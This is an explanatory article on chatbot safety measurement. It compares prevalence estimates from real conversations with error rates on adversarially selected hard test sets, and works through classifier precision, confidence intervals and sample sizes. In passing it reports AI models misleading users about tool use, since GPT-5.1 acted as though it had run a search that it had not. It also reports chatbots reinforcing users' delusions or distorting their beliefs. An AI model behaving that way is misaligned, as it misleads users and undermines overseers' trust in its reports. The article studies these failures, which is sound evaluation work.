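# Why chatbot developers test on hard cases before release as well as measuring real use

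## Two ways to measure whether a chatbot is safe

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. The best known, ChatGPT, had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). In a small share of conversations, a bad reply could do serious harm because the user is thinking about suicide, losing touch with reality or planning to hurt someone. Developers have two ways to measure how well their chatbots handle such conversations. They estimate how often the chatbot fails across real conversations. They also test it, usually before release, on hard cases chosen because chatbots tend to get them wrong.

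The two methods can give very different results. On 23 April 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-5.5 with a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests. *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 0.822 on a set of hard cases about harassment, so it failed about 18% of them. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.056% of the model's conversation turns in ordinary use, or 56 in every 100,000, would break its harassment policy. The failure rate on the hard cases is more than 300 times the estimated rate in ordinary use.

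Both figures can be right because the 18% is a share of difficult conversations, while the 0.056% is a share of all turns, including those about recipes and spreadsheets. In the artificial case where every harassment failure came from turns as difficult as the test cases, and the model failed 18% of those, only about one in 320 turns would need to be that difficult to produce the lower figure.

The figures are OpenAI's own, and the smaller one, 0.056%, is a forecast. OpenAI made it before release by running GPT-5.5 on earlier users' conversations, without the other safeguards used in the live service. By July 2026, when OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, it had changed its method too much to check the April estimates fairly against real use. The 0.056% is therefore rough, but if it were ten times too low, the gap would still be about thirtyfold.

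### The terms, with one conversation as the example

The table illustrates six terms with a hypothetical conversation. In it, a user spends an hour telling a chatbot about a lost job and a broken marriage, then writes that there is no point in being here any more.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | The conversations real users have with the released chatbot | The exchange itself, as it happens |
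| Offline evaluation | A test on a fixed or simulated set of conversations, outside the live service and usually before release | Engineers give a saved copy of the conversation to an unreleased model, whose reply no user will see |
| Prevalence | The share of all users, messages or responses that have a given property | The share of one week's users who write something like this |
| Hard test set | An offline evaluation made of cases that testers chose because models are likely to fail on them | A thousand conversations like this one, where the danger shows only in hints |
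| Grader | The person or model that decides whether a response passes | A psychiatrist, or a second language model with a written policy, reads the reply and marks it |
| Error rate | The share of graded responses that fail the stated standard, on the stated set of conversations | If 40 of the thousand replies fail, the error rate on that set is 4% |

A prevalence figure needs a unit, such as users or messages. One person in distress may send two hundred messages in an evening and another only one, so the share of users and the share of messages can differ widely for the same problem in the same week.

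A chatbot's measured error rate depends on the grader as well as the set of conversations. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, sorts graders into code, language models and people. Human judgment is the reference standard, but it is slow and expensive. Model graders can handle large numbers of open-ended replies if they are calibrated against human judgment, but they also make mistakes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on OpenAI's hard cases about hate, down from 0.943 for the previous model. When OpenAI investigated, it found that some of the apparent errors were the grader's, because it had been marking translations of hateful text as failures even though OpenAI's policy allows them.

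### OpenAI's reasons for using both

OpenAI explained its approach in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The post accompanied an update to ChatGPT's default model, which more than 170 mental health experts had worked on. It covered three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

Conversations that raise safety concerns are very rare. OpenAI initially estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. When the share is this small, a slight change in how cases are counted can change the result a great deal. An automatic detector sensitive enough to find most of the true cases will also flag many false ones. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods matured and as its users changed. For these reasons, it does not rely on measurements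 of real use alone.

OpenAI also runs offline evaluations, which concentrate on especially difficult or high-risk scenarios. It chooses examples that are highly likely to draw an undesired response, a practice known as adversarial selection. "Adversarial" refers to how the examples are chosen, and the user in one may be frightened or confused rather than hostile. The tests are kept hard enough that OpenAI's models do not approach a perfect score, and graders rate each response on several safety conditions. OpenAI expects the tests to show where its models still need work and to measure progress more precisely than typical conversations would allow.

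OpenAI warns in the post that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic." On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, its automated graders judged that the updated model behaved as desired in 92% of cases, and the previous model in 27%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, explains that the company built the set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. The 27% therefore does not show that ChatGPT had been mishandling nearly three-quarters of its conversations with people in psychosis or mania.

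Testing on hard cases makes sense because failures are rare in real use, which makes them hard to count, and a hard test set produces many of them. But a model that improves on hard cases may not improve by as much in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI did not claim that it would. For ordinary use, the company separately estimated reductions of 65% to 80% in responses that fell short of its standard.

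OpenAI has held this position since. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the warning almost word for word and adds that the difficult tests for users under 18 should not be read as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in typical use. OpenAI's update of 7 October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), still has a section on hard cases.

### Before release and after it

Developers can't measure how a model performs in real use until people are using it. If a reply encourages someone to act on suicidal thoughts, the developer can only measure the harm after it has happened. Anthropic makes a similar point about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps), noting that monitoring a live system shows how it really performs, but that problems reach users before the developer knows about them. Automated tests affect no users and can run after every change to the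 software, but they give developers false confidence when the test cases don't resemble what users do.

An offline test can give results while the developer can still retrain the model, add safeguards or hold back the release, but only if the test already exists. OpenAI created its hard sets on mental health and emotional reliance for the October 2025 update, so neither existed when the previous version of the default model launched on 15 August. When OpenAI later tested that version, it scored 0.273 on the mental health set and 0.507 on the emotional reliance set. These scores, called not_unsafe, are the share of responses that contain nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. They are low partly because of how OpenAI picked the cases. Still, a developer that had these scores in August could have considered them before the launch, seven weeks before the replacement came. OpenAI has since made both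 tests part of its safety review before release, beginning with the GPT-5.1 models.

OpenAI draws many of its hard cases from difficult conversations in real use, so a failure that users ran into with one model can become a test for the next.

OpenAI produced both GPT-5.5 figures before release, which shows that offline tests can estimate how often failures will occur in real use as well as test hard cases. It measured the 18% on difficult conversations and the 0.056% on a broadly representative sample of recent traffic, with the new model writing the last reply in each conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, call this second method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They note that its estimates can inform the decision to release, and they developed it partly because the usual tests can miss failures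 that developers then discover only after launch.

### Four questions a developer may ask

Whether a chatbot is safe is too broad a question to answer with a single measurement. A developer may want to know how often the chatbot fails in use, how it behaves in the worst plausible cases, whether the new model is better than the old one, or whether a new kind of failure has appeared. Evidence that settles one of these questions may be nearly useless for another.

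To measure prevalence, or how often a chatbot fails in use, developers need a representative sample of conversations. A hard test set is not enough by itself, because its makers left out nearly everything people normally talk about. Even a failure rate that looks negligible matters, because with a billion weekly users, a failure that affects one user in 100,000 affects 10,000 people a week.

Hard-case testing is better for the worst plausible cases, since a representative sample may not contain any. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI says it does not expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. To find out what the model does in such a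 situation, a tester has to construct one or look for one. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is typically clear only from the whole exchange. OpenAI therefore describes deployment simulation as "a complement to, not a replacement for," adversarial testing.

Public arguments about chatbot safety often confuse these two questions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-American campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds to open four ChatGPT accounts and asked about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders and drugs. It judged that about 41% of its queries received harmful replies. OpenAI responded that the method did not reflect how people usually use ChatGPT, according to Independent en Español's *ChatGPT escribió una nota suicida para un “adolescente”*. That objection is fair if someone reads the 41% as the share of teenagers'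 conversations that go wrong. But it does not excuse the replies, because a 13-year-old who asks such a question will still get whatever answer the model gives, however unusual the question is.

When a developer checks whether a new model is better than the old one, the difference between their scores matters more than the absolute level. Both models have to be tested on the same conversations and scored by the same grader. On the hard harassment cases, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 and its predecessor 0.790, and OpenAI judged the two models to be on par across all its categories. Scores from system cards published months apart are a poor basis for this comparison because, as OpenAI cautions, policies, graders and test cases all change in between. A developer can compare the models on hard cases or on a representative sample, and the two methods may rank the models differently.

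A new kind of failure is the hardest of the four to test for, because a fixed test covers only what its designers thought of. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. None of the failure categories OpenAI was tracking at the time covered this. Williams and colleagues later showed that an automated search through simulated conversations, with no particular failure specified in advance, would have found the behaviour before release. They regard this as limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. A new failure that appeared only in conversations with suicidal users would be far rarer in any such sample, and so easier to miss.

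## What measurement of real conversations shows

To find out how often a chatbot fails in use, a developer has to find the few relevant conversations among millions and then judge the chatbot's replies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates based on large numbers of real conversations. These estimates give a sense of scale but are not precise counts.

### From a sample to an estimate

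Measurement starts with a taxonomy, a written guide that defines the harm and describes good and bad replies. OpenAI writes a taxonomy for each kind of sensitive conversation and asks outside mental health experts to review its definitions. These definitions affect every number that follows. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions, and they rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. The risk to a user's beliefs is mild if Claude lets a wrong statistic pass and severe if it confirms a delusion. A study that counted everything from mild upwards would report a far higher rate than one that counted only severe cases in the same conversations.

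The developer then draws a random sample of conversations and removes names and account details. Williams and colleagues instead drew individual user messages at random from ChatGPT traffic, so a conversation with fifty messages was more likely to enter their sample than one with two.

People can't read a million conversations, so researchers use a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to flag the ones that may be relevant. The classifier here is usually a language model with written instructions. Sharma and colleagues used a small, cheap model to discard conversations that were irrelevant to their question, such as purely technical work. In a check, this model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations and wrongly discarded the rest.

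A more capable model, or a person, grades what remains. The developer can then measure how many users show signs of a problem and, separately, how often the chatbot responds badly to them. A user in crisis may get an excellent reply, so finding many users with signs of a problem doesn't mean the chatbot often responds badly.

Finally, the developer applies the sample's rate to all traffic. Sharma and colleagues calculated that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. They based the rate on conversations with Claude and expect rates to vary substantially between chatbots, so the number illustrates scale and is not an estimate for ChatGPT or any other product.

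### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI's post of 27 October 2025 gave estimates for three areas. The last column of the table shows OpenAI's estimate of how much less often its models' responses fell short of its standard after the update.

| Area | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages | Fall in responses below standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency | 0.01% show such signs | 65% |
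| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.05% contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% show potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% show it | About 80% |

The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these small shares come to 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million whose conversations suggest plans to harm themselves and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy attachment. Adding the three together would overstate the total because OpenAI counts some people in more than one group. The figures are also based on what people typed, which is weaker evidence than a diagnosis.

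For suicide, the user and message columns differ in criteria as well as units. The user figure counts only people who show explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes messages with implicit signs or suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing one figure by the other therefore won't show how many such messages a typical person in crisis sends.

Rounding also matters at this scale. A published figure of 0.01% could be rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, a threefold range.

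The last column shows the updated model's relative falls from the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 15 August, but OpenAI did not give the starting rates. A drop from 20% of responses to 7% is a 65% fall, and so is a drop from 0.2% to 0.07%. In 100,000 sensitive conversations with one response each, the first drop would mean 13,000 fewer bad responses and the second 130. OpenAI measured a large improvement, but readers can't work out how many bad responses remained.

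### Counting one case in 10,000

OpenAI estimates that one in 10,000 messages suggests psychosis or mania. At that rate, even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is a true case and that a classifier correctly labels 99% of true cases and 99% of ordinary conversations. A million conversations contain 100 true cases, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. Its recall, the share of true cases that it flags, is 99%, but its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are true cases, is only about 1%. Estimating the rate of true cases from the raw number of flags would give about 1% of conversations, which is about 100 times the true rate.

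The table compares this classifier with two variants on the same million conversations.

| Classifier | True cases flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged | Precision | Share of all conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 99% of cases, wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% | 1.01% |
| Finds 99% of cases, wrongly flags 0.9% of the rest | 99 | 8,999 | 1.1% | 0.91% |
| Finds 60% of cases, wrongly flags 0.001% of the rest | 60 | 10 | 86% | 0.007% |

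The classifier's false-positive rate is a tenth of a percentage point lower in the second row than in the first. That removes 1,000 flags, ten times the number of true cases in the sample, although nothing about the users has changed. If a company improved its classifier this way and reported raw flags, distress would appear to have fallen by 10%.

A developer who knows the classifier's error rates can subtract the expected number of false flags from the total. If the false-positive rate is exactly 1%, subtracting 9,999 from 10,098 flags leaves the 99 true ones. But if the developer assumes 1% and the real rate is 0.99%, the classifier produces only 9,998 flags in all, so an error of a hundredth of a percentage point reduces the estimate from 99 true cases to minus one. To know the rate precisely enough, the developer would have to check a very large number of ordinary conversations by hand.

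The third row shows the drawback of requiring high precision. Most flags are now correct, but the classifier misses 40 of the 100 cases, and the raw estimate is 30% too low. The missed cases are unlikely to be random. A strict classifier catches users who state their intentions outright but tends to miss those who only hint, and the chatbot may well miss the same hints. If so, the developer would be grading replies to the users whose intentions are easiest for the chatbot to recognise, and would underestimate its failure rate.

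In its post, OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off but does not give its system's precision or recall, so readers cannot tell how far off the 0.01% might be.

A second, more careful round of grading improves precision. If another classifier, also right 99% of the time, reviewed the 10,098 flagged conversations in the first row, it would keep 98 true cases and 100 false ones, raising precision from 1% to about 50%. This assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both may misclassify the same text, such as a novelist's draft of a suicidal character's speech, which would reduce the gain.

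A measured percentage fall can be correct despite errors that would make an estimate of prevalence badly wrong. Suppose only 1% of flagged conversations are true cases, and the chatbot's replies in the other 99% all pass. If the failure rate among true cases dropped from 20% to 7%, the measured rate among flagged conversations would drop from 0.2% to 0.07%. Both measured rates would be a hundred times too low, but the 65% fall would be correct. This is a reason to trust OpenAI's percentage falls more than its prevalence figures, as long as the classifier and the mix of conversations stayed much the same between the two measurements.

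### Two studies of Claude conversations

Anthropic has published more detail about its methods. Both of its studies used Clio, a tool in which language models label and summarise conversations so that researchers can see patterns without reading individual users' chats.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) measured how often people turn to Claude for emotional or psychological reasons. The researchers began with 4,459,238 randomly chosen conversations from free and paid Pro accounts, dated 6 to 18 April 2025. They removed requests to write content, such as stories and blog posts. A Claude model then sorted the rest and classed 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the original sample, as emotional support, personal advice, companionship or similar. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. No category averaged more than 1.15 conversations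 per user, so a few heavy users did not account for the result.

Anthropic's *Appendix* to the study (2025) reports that three people checked the model's labels by labelling 100 conversations whose users had agreed to share them. They agreed with the model on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. This is reasonable support for the 2.9% figure, but weaker support for the rarest categories, because a random hundred conversations from the full sample would most likely contain no companionship or roleplay.

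The study provides little evidence about how often Claude responds badly. Claude pushed back against users in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, but the researchers did not assess whether it should have done so more often. They also did not examine the reinforcement of delusions, which they considered a critical subject for separate study.

Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring failure. They studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 and found that 0.076% carried a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's view of reality. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, a broad category that includes abuse and financial collapse as well as suicidal thoughts.

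The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message Claude had drafted. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% had taken actions they regretted or recognised as unlike them.

The 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of psychosis or mania, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's replies created a risk, and many of those users showed no sign of illness. In one common pattern, Claude told users with undue confidence what someone else was thinking or feeling.

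Sampling error in the Claude study is small. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.048% figure is 0.045% to 0.052%. But that interval doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes. In the researchers' check, more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's, a measure that would still count a moderate case rated as severe.

Such near misses matter a lot for an estimate of severe cases. The study describes 7,200 conversations with a moderate or severe risk to the user's view of reality, but the severe rate of 0.076% of 1.5 million gives only about 1,140, so at least 6,000 must have been moderate. If the model rated one in ten moderate cases a level too high, more than half of the severe cases would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues don't claim this kind of precision and offer their figures as a broad picture.

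The average also combines very different rates for different subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use. If more programmers signed up, Claude's overall rate would fall without any change in its replies to everyone else.

### Gaps in the evidence

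Usage data can warn a developer about a weakness that a new model may inherit, but they contain none of the new model's replies.

Measurements of real use also cover only the conversations a developer may examine. Williams and colleagues used chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history. People may choose that mode for the subjects they least want recorded. If the missing conversations made up a fifth of traffic and failed three times as often as the rest, the true failure rate would be 40% higher than the measured one.

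Sharma and colleagues' first classifier removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the rates they report don't measure how Claude responds to someone planning violence.

Much of the harm happens after the chat ends, where the developer can't see it. A user who follows bad advice and regrets it may never come back to say so. Sharma and colleagues didn't track users across conversations, and they regard their figures for harm that had already happened as probable lower bounds. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so they had no regret for the study to detect.

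User ratings don't fill this gap. In a separate set of conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users came to believe something false. A developer that relied on complaints to find this kind of failure would miss much of it, and might mistake it for good service.

Changes over time are hard to explain because many other things change along with the model. Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that risky ones became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, at about that time. But the rise took several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have appeared at once. The data can't separate the models' effect from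 two other possible causes. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or users may have sent fewer complaints about plain errors as the models made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback.

OpenAI's falls of 65% to 80% raise the same difficulty. Alongside the new model, the company had widened access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It attributes the fall for suicide and self-harm to both the added safeguards and the improved model. Failure rates can also change while the same model stays in service, as the developer updates the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation.

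A developer choosing between two models needs to know whether the model or a safeguard produced the better reply, though it makes little difference to a user.

### Whether outsiders can check the figures

On 28 October 2025, the day after OpenAI's post, the New York Times published an essay by Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted it as *Moral hazard*. Adler called the new statistics a small step, but objected that OpenAI had left out the earlier figures that would show whether things had improved. He asked for regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other safety data this way.

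Adler is right that a single set of figures can't show a trend. Earlier prevalence estimates would show whether more users were in distress, but that depends largely on who uses ChatGPT. To judge whether ChatGPT was treating those users better, the public would need its failure rates over time, and OpenAI had published only the percentages by which those rates fell.

Adler had also warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them, as Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* (2025). The public therefore can't know whether OpenAI would have published its numbers if they had shown a decline, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

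A week after the post, Georgetown Law (2025) published a longer criticism by three former officials of US consumer protection agencies. They wrote that OpenAI had not described in detail how it identified problem conversations, had not explained why it left out conditions such as substance abuse, and had not committed to regular updates. They think occasional snapshots on measures the company picks are not enough. They want consistent criteria that let the public see whether harm is falling.

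OpenAI warned in the post that its estimates might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. This is sensible, since it would be a mistake to keep a poor classifier just to preserve a trend line. But a lower figure next year might then reflect only a new classifier. A company can deal with this by running the old and new methods on the same conversations and publishing both results.

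OpenAI's later publications do not all continue the October series. *An update on our mental health-related work*, from February 2026, mentions new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health but contains no new prevalence figures.

The later study by Williams and colleagues partly answers the criticism. They graded about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of tools. For each kind, they used the same grading instructions before and after a model's release, so the two rates can be compared. However, they counted the chatbot's failures, so their figures can't update the October estimates of how many users are in distress.

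Outsiders still can't inspect the conversations behind any of these numbers. They can reuse some of the methods, because Sharma and colleagues published their classification instructions for others to use on other chatbots. Outsiders can also study WildChat, a public collection of anonymised ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish the transcripts.

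Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could be used in place of private data. They had three newer models each write replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the resulting failure rates with those in ChatGPT's real traffic. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. An outside group could therefore learn roughly how common many failures are without OpenAI's help. The estimates may be worse for conversations about suicide or psychosis, since people who have agreed to let their conversations be published may avoid these subjects.

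## The statistics of rare failures

Rare failures would be hard to measure even if a developer had a perfect grader and access to every conversation. If a chatbot fails a few times in 100,000 responses, a large random sample still contains only a handful of failures, and that count can double or halve by chance from one sample to the next.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose the true failure rate is 5 in 100,000 and the developer grades 100,000 random responses. The sample will contain five failures on average, but three or eight would be unremarkable. The developer sees only the count and has to estimate the true rate from it. Five observed failures give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 11.7 in 100,000, a sevenfold range. If the true rate were at the lower end, a sample this size would contain five or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end,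 the sample would contain five or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

The precision of a measured failure rate depends on how many failures the sample contains, not how many responses. Once there are a few dozen failures, the margin of error as a share of the estimate is roughly two divided by the square root of the number of failures, so 100 failures give a margin of about 20%. Reducing it to 10% takes nearly 400 failures. If one response in 20,000 fails, the developer would have to grade almost 8 million responses to find that many.

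The count may also be zero. The chatbot may still fail sometimes, but the number of responses tested limits how high its failure rate could plausibly be. If the failure rate is r, the chance that n independent responses are all safe is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with zero failures is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − r) ≈ −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so r is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

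By this rule, a random sample of 1,000 conversations with no failures rules out only failure rates above 0.3%. A million conversations with no failures still allow a rate of up to three per million. To show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in ten million conversations, a developer would need about 30 million conversations without one. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses 40% of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 5/n.

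Williams and colleagues used a stricter version of the rule of three when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. Their audit could easily miss a behaviour that appeared only once, so they relied on it only for behaviours that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and kept the total chance of missing any of them at 5%. Under these assumptions, finding nothing new rules out only behaviours more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.4 in 100,000, but that limit holds only if the audit reliably catches behaviours that appear just once.

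### Telling two models apart

Comparing two rare rates takes far more data than estimating one. Williams and colleagues give failure rates for replies about self-harm, both in real use and on OpenAI's hard test set. In use, the rate was 5.0 in 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 3.7 in 100,000 for GPT-5.4. On the hard set, the rates were 4.7% and 1.3%. If these were the true rates, a developer would have to grade far more responses from real use than from the hard set to detect the difference between the models.

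The answer depends on how often the developer is willing to be wrong. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference between two equally good models, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 80% is the test's power. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of responses per model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

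The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and together they give a multiplier of 7.85. The term in square brackets measures how much the two results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the gap between them. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models' test scores, offers the same kind of calculation.

| Step | In use | Hard test set |
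|---|---|---|
| p₁, GPT-5.2 | 0.000050 | 0.047 |
| p₂, GPT-5.4 | 0.000037 | 0.013 |
| p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) | 0.0000870 | 0.0576 |
| (p₁ − p₂)² | 0.000000000169 | 0.001156 |
| Third row divided by fourth | About 515,000 | About 49.8 |
| Multiplied by 7.85 | About 4.04 million | About 391 |

The developer needs about 390 responses per model on the hard set but about 4 million in use, more than 10,000 times as many. Most of this gap exists because failures are rarer in use. GPT-5.2 failed about 940 times as often on the hard set. The rest is mainly because the failure rate fell by 72% on the hard set but by only 26% in use. If the hard-set rate had also fallen by only 26%, the developer would have needed about 4,100 hard cases.

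The figure of 390 is slightly too low. It relies on an approximation that is rough for small counts, and with 390 cases the developer would expect only about 18 failures from one model and five from the other. A standard correction raises the requirement to about 450.

Williams and colleagues had samples from real use of about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, well short of 4 million. The published rates therefore imply only about 10 and 26 failures. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 4.7 per 100,000 conversations to a rise of 2.1. Even if the true rates were 5.0 and 3.7 per 100,000, samples of this size would have only about a one in nine chance of showing a statistically significant difference. The figures from real use therefore can't establish that GPT-5.4 handled self-harm better than GPT-5.2.

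A developer can reduce the number of hard cases it needs by giving both models the same ones and comparing the results case by case. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this removes some of the chance variation when two models tend to fail the same questions. In the most favourable case, where GPT-5.4 fails only on conversations that GPT-5.2 also fails, the number needed drops from 390 to about 220. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a 164-question test on which models score around 50%. A gap between two models must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant when comparing overall scores, but a question-by-question comparison can detect a gap of about 8. In live use, each conversation normally gets a reply from only one model, so the developer can't pair the results.

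A test contains less information than its size suggests when many of its cases are similar. If testers write 390 conversations as variations on 40 scenarios, a model that misreads one scenario may fail every variation of it. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. A test would need about nine times as many questions to make up for that.

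Grading several replies to each case also helps, because it averages out the randomness in the model's replies, but it doesn't reduce the variation that comes from which cases the testers chose. In Miller's worked example, where questions range evenly from impossible to easy, a second reply per question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of replies can cut it by more than two-thirds.

All these calculations concern only the precision of the hard-set comparison. Testing 390 hard cases can show that GPT-5.4 fails less often on cases of that kind, but testing even 4 million wouldn't show that it fails less often in use.

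### Two averages of the same failures

The relation between the two rates is easy to write down. Divide all conversations into situations, such as one in which the user asks directly about self-harm and one in which the user hints at it over an hour. For each situation s, let f(s) be the chance that the model fails, p(s) the situation's share of real conversations and q(s) its share of the hard test set. Then:

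Rate in use = sum of p(s) × f(s)

Error rate on the hard set = sum of q(s) × f(s)

The failure rates in testing and in real use are averages of the same failure probabilities with different weights. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

Because the weights differ, a new model can improve on one average and get worse on the other. In the hypothetical example below, a model can fail in only two situations, which together make up 1.01% of conversations.

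| Situation | Share of real use, p | Share of hard set, q | Old model's failure rate | New model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks directly | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| The user only hints | 0.01% | 90% | 20% | 8% |

In every 100,000 real conversations, the old model fails 3.0 times (1.0 from direct questions and 2.0 from hints) and the new model fails 3.8 times (3.0 from direct questions and 0.8 from hints). On the hard set, the old model fails 18.0% of cases and the new one 7.2%. The developer could truthfully report a 60% fall in failures on hard cases while users experienced 27% more failures.

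Both averages are correct. The new model is much better at recognising hints, which is what the testers wanted to know, but slightly worse in a situation that is 100 times as common. Whether it is the better model depends partly on how harmful each kind of failure is, which neither average measures.

If the new model fails no more often than the old one in any situation, its average failure rate can't be higher on hard tests or in real use, whatever weight each situation gets. A developer therefore gives stronger evidence by publishing a score for each situation than by publishing only the total.

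In OpenAI's figures for disallowed sexual content, the two averages moved in opposite directions between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The rate fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the hard set but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 responses in real use. With about 200,000 conversations for each model, this rise is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The figures can't show whether GPT-5.2 had become worse in common situations or users had begun asking for different things.

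A fixed hard set avoids this ambiguity, because q(s) stays the same when the users change.

### Why hard-case scores can't simply be converted

A tester who knows both sets of weights can undo the selection. The method is importance weighting, which multiplies each test result by p(s)/q(s). Situations that the test over-represents then count for less, and those it under-represents count for more. The q(s) cancels:

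Sum of q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × f(s) = sum of p(s) × f(s)

In the example, a direct question gets a weight of 1% ÷ 10%, or 0.1, and a hint gets 0.01% ÷ 90%, or about 0.00011. Applying these weights to the old model's results converts 18.0% back to 3.0 in 100,000.

This works only if the test includes every situation in which the model fails in use. If the testers never thought of a situation, its q(s) is zero, and no weight can correct for its absence from the test.

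Even with correct weights, the estimate can be very imprecise. Suppose the hard set in the example has 1,000 conversations, 100 of them with direct questions. The old model fails on 0.1% of direct questions, so about nine tests in ten will contain no such failure and give a weighted estimate of about 2 in 100,000. A single such failure raises the estimate by 10 in 100,000, to about 12. The average over many tests is the correct 3.0, but almost no single test gives that figure. The estimate is imprecise because the testers put most of their cases where the model fails most often and include too few direct questions, which produce a third of its failures in use.

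A hand-picked test set usually has no such weights. To calculate q(s), the testers would have to choose cases by a random procedure with known probabilities, such as taking one in ten flagged conversations and one in 10,000 of the rest. If they pick conversations because an earlier model failed on them or an expert finds them worrying, nobody can say how likely each one was to be included. If testers wrote a conversation themselves, it may not even be clear which real conversations it represents.

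The testers would also need p(s), the share of real conversations in each situation. This share is hard to measure for rare situations, and a hard test set lets testers avoid measuring it. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample conversations in which failures are more likely and then correct for the bias. That could work because the sampling rule would be known from the start.

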